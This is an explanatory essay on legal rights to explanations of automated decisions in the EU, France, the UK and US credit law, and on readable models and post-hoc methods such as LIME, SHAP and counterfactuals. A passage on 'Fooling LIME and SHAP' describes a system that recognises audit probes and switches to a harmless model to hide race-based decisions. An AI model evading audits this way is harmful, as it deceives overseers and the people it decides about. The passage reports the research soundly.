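The timetable suggests that the delay does not apply to Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended provision, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The later date covers only sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions mentions it. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the wording of Article 86 unchanged and justifies the delay only for obligations in those three sections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives 2 August 2026 as the provision's starting date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026)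 supports this reading, describing the delay as limited to individual obligations and certain kinds of system.

Other summaries suggest that Article 86 is postponed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) refers simply to postponing "the rules on high-risk AI systems". SZA, a law firm, tells companies that provide or deploy Annex III systems that their obligations begin in December 2027. Taken literally, both statements would include Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) has no entry for the article. These summaries carry less weight than the text of the law, but the text also has difficulties.

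Article 86 applies only where there is a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes the systems in that annex high-risk, has been postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no system legally has that status yet. The counterargument is that Article 86 names the annex directly, so anyone can tell which systems it means.

Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. It exempts systems introduced before the Chapter III date until their design changes significantly. As amended, it exempts their operators, including deployers, from "this Regulation", not just from the high-risk duties, and the only general exception is for prohibited practices. Every Annex III system in use today was introduced before December 2027, so read literally, Article 111 means that Article 86 does not apply to any of them. A court might read it more narrowly. According to the amendment's preamble,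 the grace period is meant to give providers time and spare existing models new requirements or certification, and explaining a refusal to an applicant has little to do with either purpose.

On balance, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but most deployers have a strong defence against it for now. That defence could last as long as the exemption, which ends for public bodies in August 2030 at the latest.

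Even if the woman already has a right under Article 86, she may not know that she has reason to use it. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but it is in section 3 of Chapter III and so does not apply yet. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that people often learn about the system only through this notice. Until the courts settle whether she already has a right under Article 86, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

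### The stricter French rule

France sets a higher standard for public bodies. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a data protection law that allowed officials to make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm, but only because of the safeguards around such decisions (decision 2018-765 DC). The public body must control the algorithm and how it develops, so that the body can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the algorithm processed their case.

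The Council also concluded from this that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. It also ruled out fully automated decisions where a protected secret prevents the body from disclosing how the algorithm works. CK's case in Austria led to a balancing exercise, whereas a French public body in the same position would have to involve a human or use a different system.

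Most neural networks don't fall under the ban on self-revising algorithms, because they stop learning before anyone uses them and so don't revise their rules while processing applications. The requirement to explain each case in detail is harder to meet. An office's provider might also replace the rented model with a new version. The model wouldn't have revised itself, but the office could hardly claim to control how the system develops.

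French administrative law specifies some of that detail. On request, a public body must tell the person how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weightings it applied to that person. As under the Canadian draft, an office could comply easily if it used a points table but would struggle if it used a language model.

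### The UK's Article 22C

The UK has loosened its rules since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

When an organisation makes a decision about someone without "meaningful human involvement", Article 22C requires it to give that person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can add detail to these safeguards by regulation.

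The article doesn't use the word "explanation". The UK has kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, so applicants can make much the same argument as CK. But British courts aren't bound by EU judgments from after 2020, though they may take them into account. A British office would be wise to give specific reasons, because a person who knows only that a computer refused her has little basis for contesting the decision.

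### Specific reasons in US credit law

American credit law has the most detailed rules. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, the notice, called an adverse-action notice, must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of her right to request them. The regulation's official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

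The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal reason, even one that makes no apparent sense. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". Dirutigliano and Baldini mention dog ownership, which researchers have found to correlate with lower creditworthiness. A lender whose model turned someone down mainly for owning a dog would have to say so.

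Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she scored 10 points for existing debts against an average of 25, 20 for income against 28, and 27 for length of residence against 31. She fell short by 15, 8 and 4 points, so the notice would list existing debts first and income second. A neural network gives no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs some other way to rank the factors.

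The duty requires a notice to name the specific factors that counted, but requires little explanation of how they counted. A notice may list "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too long or too short. Selbst and Barocas describe an old scoring rule under which points fell after six months of residence and recovered only after several years. An applicant scored under that rule could misread the phrase and draw the wrong conclusion.

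The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they may not simply tick the nearest item on the sample form. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with dozens of other documents in May 2025, but the duty would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B covered discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes, but not the content of these notices.

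### What an adequate explanation must contain

No single law requires everything below. The list combines the demands of the European and American rules, with the hardship grant as the example.

1. The part the system played. The woman should know whether it refused her outright or gave a caseworker a recommendation. (AI Act, French law)
2. The personal data it used, including the note in her file as well as her income, child and arrears. (GDPR, French law)
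3. The main reasons for her own result. "You did not meet our criteria" is not a reason. (GDPR, AI Act, US credit law)
4. Reasons that the system actually applied, not ones that merely sound right. (GDPR, US credit law)
5. How those reasons counted, through their weights or through a change that would have led to a different result. (French law for weights; the CJEU suggests the second)
6. Language that she can follow without expert help, at a length she will read. (GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive)
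7. A way to contest the decision before a person who can change it. (GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive, UK law)
8. Underlying records that an authority or court can examine if the office claims secrecy. (GDPR)

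## Models whose decision rule can be read

A benefits office can explain its decisions completely and faithfully without separate explanation software if it uses a readable model, meaning one whose whole decision rule a person can follow. Common kinds are points tables, short decision trees and additive models, which add up one curve per input.

### The hardship grant as a points table

Suppose the office publishes the following invented rule, under which a grant needs 50 points.

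| Fact | Points available | The woman's case | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money left each month after rent | 30 below 600 euros, 15 from 600 to 899, none above | 640 euros | 15 |
| Children | 10 each, up to 30 | One | 10 |
| Documented arrears | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| Total | | | 45 |

The office refuses her because she is five points short. She would have had 60 points if she had less than 600 euros left, or 55 if she had a second child.

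The office could print this table in her refusal letter, along with the two changes that would have led to a grant. It could also say that software totalled the points with no official involved, and name someone who can review the result. The letter would then meet all eight items on the legal checklist.

She would know what part the software played and which of her data it used. The table has only three lines, so she could be sure that the note in her file made no difference. The reasons are the ones the system applied, because the explanation is the rule itself. The table gives their weights, and she needs only addition to follow them. She would also know what to contest. If the office overlooked 50 euros of monthly rent, for example, she has 590 euros left and qualifies. A judge could check the result from the table and three facts, and a published rule leaves no trade secret to protect.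 Only the review and the statement about the software's role depend on the office rather than the type of model.

### How software learns readable rules

Officials can write such a table themselves, or software can learn one from past cases. The same is true of a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The grant table would make a short tree. Applicants with documented arrears qualify if they have less than 600 euros left, 600 to 899 euros and at least two children, or 900 euros or more and at least three children. Applicants without documented arrears qualify only if they have less than 600 euros left and at least two children.

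The usual way to learn a tree is to find the question that best separates past approvals from past refusals, divide the cases by the answer, and repeat the process within each group. Each choice is the best one available at the time, but the finished tree can be needlessly large. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. She prefers to search for the rule that minimises a single quantity:

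share of past cases the rule gets wrong + λ × size of the rule

The size might be the number of conditions, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra condition is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible rules. The CORELS algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them without evaluating them, and it found the best list of rules for one criminal-justice dataset in under a minute.

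Software can learn a points table in the same way, except that the points must be whole numbers. Rudin gives a five-line example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Being 40 or older subtracts a point, and each of the other lines, such as having at least two prior arrests, adds one. The total ranges from −1, a risk of 11.9%, to 4, a risk of 95.3%.

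An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Each x is an input, such as money left after rent, and each f is a curve that converts it into a contribution to the sum. β₀ is a starting value. For a yes-or-no question, y is the probability of "yes" and g(y) is log(y / (1 − y)), so a sum of 0 means 50% and a sum of 2 means about 88%. The grant table is a crude additive model whose curves are flat steps. With smooth curves, a person wouldn't lose 15 points by having one more euro.

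*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) describes the traditional way to learn the curves. Software builds each curve from simple ready-made functions and chooses the weights that best fit the data, with a penalty for curves that wiggle too much. A newer method, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves from many tiny decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error, and the trees for that input add up to its curve.

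These models can also include terms for pairs of inputs, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), for example if a low income should count for more when there are children. These terms are harder to read because they need a contour map instead of a curve.

### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She points out that if a separate explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. If the two agree in only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

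Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It draws on more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the rule were published, they could see that the factor is missing and allow for it.

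Cynthia Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that CORELS learned. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS.

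This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The example still shows that a secret and complicated score can be no more accurate than three lines of text.

Rudin thinks such scores persist partly because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for a rule that fits on a card. She therefore considers two possible laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The GDPR and the AI Act contain neither rule.

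### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She means mainly for tabular data, where each case is a row of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of children. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

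Larger comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks across 430 datasets, and found neither type consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, although their lead shrank over time.

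Averages can hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1. On five of them, the better of two readable methods, a decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum), scored within 0.05 of the best opaque model. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of readable method mattered even more on one dataset, where logistic regression scored 0.36 and the decision tree 0.93, against 0.97 for the best opaque model.

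*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a short formula were usually best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no questions, which include most decisions about benefits and credit, the ranking was not stable. It is therefore hard to know in advance which method will work, and an organisation has to try several on its own data. Methods that search for the smallest rule take much longer to train.

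Much of the favourable evidence concerns additive models, which are harder to read than a three-line table. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that their learned curves and contour maps are often too jagged for anyone to interpret or check against what experts know. His results also show what the less readable pairs contribute:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | Boosting machine, single curves | Boosting machine with pairs |
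|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Error (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| Bike Sharing | Error (lower is better) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| Wine Quality | Error (lower is better) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Titanic | AUC (higher is better) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Adult | AUC (higher is better) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

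AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Including pairs of inputs makes little difference on the three yes-or-no tasks but halves the error for bicycle rentals, probably because the time of day affects rentals differently on working days and weekends. Koike's own model uses 15 smooth hills and valleys, each for a pair of inputs, and reached an error of 66.0 on the bicycle dataset. Its maps are much simpler, but it achieves only part of the improvement.

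Many public benefits, such as hardship grants, go to whoever meets the criteria that the legislature or the office has chosen. If those criteria are clear and the facts are known, eligibility does not have to be predicted, so a neural network would not improve accuracy. A more complex model might help a lender, who wants to forecast whether a borrower will repay.

### Readable rules can still be unjust, too long or partly opaque

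The invented grant table has a serious flaw. A family with three children, documented arrears and 5,000 euros left after rent gets 50 points and a grant. Another family with three children has only 620 euros left but no documented arrears, so it gets 45 points and no grant. Anyone who reads the table can find this flaw, which is a strong argument for publishing it, but publishing it doesn't by itself get the second family a grant.

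Real tables have been much worse. Rudin mentions a 1928 table for predicting parole violations in which being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well" counted against a prisoner. Learning the rule from data doesn't solve the problem, since software that learns from past decisions will also learn the prejudices behind them. *FlagGAM* (2026) proposes a readable model made of simple rules, and warns that the learned rules may reflect bias or measurement errors.

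Size also limits how readable a model is. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Each applicant still follows a single path of ten questions, so the office can give her a short and faithful local explanation, but she can no longer see how the system treats everyone else.

The inputs may also come from an opaque model. Suppose a language model reads the woman's bank letters and wrongly concludes that she hasn't documented her arrears. She loses 20 points, and the office can tell her that it found no documented arrears, but it can't explain why the model missed them. The same problem arises when a lender's points table includes a credit agency's secret score. A readable rule therefore guarantees a full explanation only if every input is a fact that the person can check. Offices that use a language model to supply inputs to such a rule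 need safeguards for that step.

### Why text and images are harder

Points tables depend on inputs that keep the same meaning whatever the other entries are. "Two children" does, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. An additive model with one term per word would give "behind" the same points in "she is behind with her rent" and "she is no longer behind with her rent". Adding terms for pairs of words would help a little, but the relevant words may be pages apart.

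Readable decision rules are even harder to write for images. A colour photograph of an unpaid bill, at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, consists of three million numbers, none of which means anything alone. If the camera moves slightly, almost all of them change while the picture still shows the same bill. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a major advantage in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

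The office can have a person or a model turn documents into a few fields and apply the table to those fields. This loses any information the fields don't cover. If the caseworker's note records that the woman is about to lose her job, the table can't take that into account.

### Language models designed to be readable

Some researchers are trying to make language models themselves more readable by adding a concept bottleneck, a layer that expresses the network's internal state as scores for named concepts. The network then calculates its output from those scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues found that these models could compete with ordinary ones at classifying text, but they describe generating text as harder. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) reports models with up to 3 billion parameters and over 700 concepts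 that predicted protein sequences about as well as ordinary models, but needed training data labeled with the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a fixed list of concepts can also leave out information the task needs.

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a much larger attempt at general text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as having 8 billion learned numbers and 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. The team used software to label the text with over 33,000 concepts. The model also forms about three times as many concepts of its own, which have no labels. Just before it chooses a token, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

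h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the labelled concepts, u is the sum of the unlabelled ones, and ε is the remainder. The last step of the calculation is linear, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute each time.

In the instruction-following version, the concepts account for about 89% of the score. This includes unlabelled concepts, so the share a person could read in words is smaller. The team could have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

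The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. The instruction-following version averaged 33.6% on a different set, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. The comparison models are older and far behind the current frontier, but they were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so readability may not explain the whole gap. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale.

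Steerling-8B's developers have not tested this approach anywhere near the frontier. The model took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and slightly below the 10²³ in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models.

If Steerling-8B assessed the woman's application, the office could see how much a concept such as "household debt" contributed to the word "refused". It could not see how the model got from her file to that concept, because an ordinary neural network does that part. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. They also warn of "concept leakage", where a concept carries information beyond what its label describes, such as a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. In a benefits system, this could hide discrimination behind a harmless label.

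Another approach is to make the network's calculations simple enough to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the connections to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of ordinary models with similar ability. One part uses nine connections to choose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. Within it, one component detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a third copies that information to the end of the text.

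This kind of understanding can be tested. After working out how a model counted nested brackets, the researchers predicted that a very long list would cause it to make mistakes, and it did. But they spent roughly a day on each of the three mechanisms they examined by hand, and all three were far simpler than assessing a grant application. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining connections can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

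These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. Instead, they hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and use them as a guide to how larger models work.

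## Explaining an opaque model after it has decided

An office that already relies on an opaque model is unlikely to replace it just because nobody can understand how it decides. The office can instead feed the model altered versions of an applicant's data and build an explanation from the results, which the literature calls a post-hoc explanation. The three best-known methods only require submitting inputs and seeing outputs, so an office can use them on a model that it rents and can't inspect.

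### LIME: a simple stand-in for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For the woman whose hardship grant the office refused, the software would take these steps:

1. Invent a few thousand applicants who resemble her, by randomly changing her income, children and arrears.
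2. Run the opaque model on each of them and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the invented applicants who are most like her.
4. Find the weighted sum g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … that comes closest to those scores.
5. Report the weights w as the explanation.

A weight of −0.001 on monthly income would mean that, for people like her, each extra euro lowers the score by about 0.001. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) measures the fit by the average squared gap between the two models' scores over the neighbourhood, and calls this local faithfulness, although it compares only outputs.

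For the same model and the same applicant, the result can change with the size of the neighbourhood the software uses. Suppose the opaque model behaves exactly like the points table, which gives 15 points for 600 to 899 euros and 30 points below that. The woman has 640 euros. If the invented applicants all have between 610 and 670 euros, they all get the same points for income, and LIME gives income a weight of zero. If they have between 540 and 740 euros, income gets a clear negative weight.

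### SHAP: a share of the credit for each input

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee adapted the method to machine learning in 2017, treating the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings. The software starts from a baseline, adds the woman's real data one fact at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order in which the facts are added, so the software averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

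Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the share of input j:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group J of inputs that doesn't include j. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before j. The second is how much adding j to the group changes the score. In the usual version, v(J) is the model's average score when the inputs in J have her values and the others have values from the general population. The shares always add up to the difference between her score and the average score.

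For a model that adds up its inputs, SHAP gets the right answer. Each share is that input's own contribution minus its average contribution. If the average applicant had 14 points for children and the woman had 10, her share for children would be −4, much like the comparison that the US credit rules suggest for scoring systems. Problems arise when the effect of one input depends on another. Computing time is also a problem. Twenty inputs make more than a million groups, so software usually has to take a sample or a shortcut.

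### Two rules with the same shares

Consider a man who applies for a home-repair grant. Unlike the hardship grant, it counts arrears against applicants. He has arrears, his application is missing a document, and the office refuses him. The model might be following either of two rules:

- Rule A: either defect alone causes a refusal.
- Rule B: only the two defects together cause a refusal.

The baseline is an applicant with neither defect, and a refusal counts as 1 and a grant as 0. The defects can be added in only two orders.

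| Order | Rule A: arrears | Rule A: document | Rule B: arrears | Rule B: document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Document first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Under rule A, the first defect has the entire effect, while under rule B, the second does. Averaging gives each defect half the credit under both rules, so the office could truthfully write in either case that arrears and the missing document contributed equally.

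Under rule B, he will get the grant if he sends the document. Under rule A, sending the document alone will achieve nothing, because his arrears are enough for a refusal. The explanation is the same under both rules, so he cannot tell from it whether the document will be enough. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it measures how much each factor contributed to the refusal, and he wants to know how to reverse the decision.

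Using the whole population as the baseline changes the size of the shares, but they remain equal. If each defect occurs independently in a fifth of applicants, each share is 0.32 under rule A and 0.48 under rule B. Someone who knew the office's overall refusal rate could work out which rule was in force, but a letter that only ranks the reasons would still show them as tied.

LIME does no better if it counts all four combinations of defects equally, because it then gives each defect a weight of 0.5 under either rule. If each change from the man's real file instead cuts a combination's importance to a quarter, the weights become 0.2 each under rule A and 0.8 each under rule B, because LIME now concentrates on what happens when he fixes one thing. These weights are more useful, but he would have to know the setting to interpret them, and a refusal letter is unlikely to mention it.

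Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers any method, such as SHAP, in which the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline and the shares for a sum of two models equal the sums of the shares for each. For model classes as rich as neural networks, such shares alone can't guarantee better than random guessing about how the model would respond to a change, though some individual inferences may still be right. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question.

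### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual does just that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017, and the search solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x₀ + v) ≠ c(x₀)

x₀ is the person's data, v is a change to the data, ‖v‖ is the size of that change, and c is the model's decision. The software tries different changes, keeps those that reverse the decision, and looks for the smallest. For the home-repair grant, it would tell the two rules apart. Under rule A, the only change that works is to fix both defects. Under rule B, the man can fix either one.

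The Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested that this kind of information may be enough in some cases, and there is a good argument for it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system. That objection works against LIME, but it is much weaker against a counterfactual, which describes what the model itself does with one altered file. A court with access to the same version of the model could check the counterfactual by repeating the run, without anyone having to know how the model reached either result.

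The main difficulty is that the same refusal has many true counterfactuals. Under the points table, either less money or a second child would have got the woman her grant. Neither is sensible advice, and which change counts as "smaller" again depends on how somebody chose to measure distance.

Some changes are also impossible. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who would have succeeded if she were 50 or younger. She can't lower her age, though she may be able to cancel some credit cards. Designers can restrict the search to changes people can make, an approach known as actionable recourse. This gives her better advice, but it could also hide the fact that the lender's model penalises her age, which she would need to know for a discrimination claim. The restriction therefore suits an applicant who wants to meet the model's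 criteria better than one who wants to challenge them.

The office can also choose which true counterfactual to report, so it could mention the woman's money and leave out the note in her file. She would be better protected if she could choose some of the changes herself.

### Disagreement and manipulation

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches can explain the same decision differently even when the software works correctly, because they measure different things. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2024) ran six explanation methods on models trained on four real datasets. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether it gave them a positive or negative effect. The methods often disagreed. The data scientists the researchers surveyed had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and tended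 to use rules of thumb.

There may be no correct explanation for post hoc methods to produce. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a post about a survey of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, Srinivas writes that the field has not agreed on a single definition of feature attribution or a gold-standard test for it. Most of the accepted papers proposed another method.

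This gives an organisation room to choose the explanation that suits it. It can also build a model to deceive the explanation method, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods run the model on invented or mixed data, which often looks unlike any real person's. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such data and used it to switch between two models. Inputs that looked real went to a model that judged people by race alone, and inputs that looked invented went to a harmless one. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, LIME identified an irrelevant feature as the main reason, although race had decided every real case.

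That experiment is several years old and assumes deliberate fraud, which is probably rare. But the weakness it exploits remains, because LIME tests a model partly on cases that never arise in use. Günther and colleagues also cite later work on designing models from the start to give harmless-looking explanations, and on how hard it is to audit explanations afterwards. A refused applicant who sees only the explanation of their own decision has almost no chance of noticing these problems.

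### When an explanation rules nothing out

Even if the provider is honest and the software is correct, an explanation may contain surprisingly little information. Günther and colleagues use a lenient test for whether an explanation is informative. Of all the models the office might be using, the woman's refusal rules out those that would have given her a grant. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could decide about a random sample of other applicants.

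Whether a method clears this bar depends on how complicated the model might be.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at her exact position (a close relative of LIME) | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
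| Any change that reverses the decision | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | A function that changes only gradually, or a tree of limited depth |

The proofs work by construction. If there is no limit on the model's complexity, then for any finite list of other applicants and any pattern of decisions about them that fits her refusal, some model produces that pattern and still gives her the same explanation. For slopes, the construction adds a tiny wiggle to the function around her file, which affects no one else on the list. For SHAP, the shares depend only on the overall average and on people who have at least one value exactly in common with her, and a deep enough tree can isolate everyone else on the list.

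SHAP fails even for additive models if each feature's curve can be arbitrarily jagged. It correctly reports how much one person's 640 euros contributed to the output, but the model could still treat someone with 641 euros in any way at all.

A refused applicant learns more from a counterfactual if it is guaranteed to be the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. She then knows that applicants who differ from her by less than that would also have been refused. Most software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error, though, and cannot offer that guarantee.

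These results describe the worst case. Real models have a limited size, and training rarely produces functions as contrived as those in the proofs. The proofs also assume tabular inputs that vary continuously, so they don't directly cover a form of yes-or-no questions. But they undermine the idea that an office can hand over a LIME or SHAP result and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. Readers also need to know how quickly the model's score can change, and an office that can't inspect the model may be unable to find out.

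### Whether these methods can show that a decision was wrong

Advice about what to change assumes that the refusal was correct. A person who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs grounds for overturning it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision be revoked.

Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the usual methods can supply it. They judge a lender's decisions by its own standard. If the lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, a refusal is wrong when the applicant's true chance, given her data, is above that threshold.

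Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, and she objects that this seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if larger loans should never help, and the stand-in fits the model well enough, then the model's estimate is wrong for some applicant similar to her, but not necessarily for her. The same applies to counterfactuals. If the model refuses her at 640 euros and accepts an otherwise identical applicant at 639, and the two deserve the same treatment, one decision must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's.

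A lender could accept all this and still stand by its refusal, since almost every model makes mistakes somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would be harder to dismiss.

**Equally good models with conflicting results.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the lender trains 100 models, varying only these choices, and 70 output a refusal for the applicant while 30 output an acceptance. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The lender needs a reason to trust the one it happened to pick.

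**Wrong data.** If the man's missing document was on file, and the model grants his application once the entry is corrected, the refusal can't stand unless the office rejects its own model's result. To find out whether the error changed the decision, he needs to see his data and have the office rerun the model with his proposed corrections. This is a counterfactual in which the applicant, not the office, chooses the change.

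If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce dated drafts that weren't among its inputs. The software may have processed those inputs correctly and still be wrong about her.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to such evidence. Their first category suits lending better than the hardship grant, because lending relies on forecasts. If 30 of 100 models would approve the woman's application, the office should check its written criteria rather than go by how many models agree.

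### Górski's "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks this whole approach gives applicants the wrong kind of explanation. He argues that technical explanations are often so complex that they obscure the reasons for a credit decision, creating a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender complies on paper but the borrower learns nothing useful. He points out that developers designed these methods to find faults in models, and that lawyers who saw passages of text highlighted by such software were unsure how to interpret them.

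Other evidence supports him on this point. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) drew on a collection of more than 18,000 papers and found that only 0.7% backed up their claims that people could understand the explanations by testing them on people. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so.

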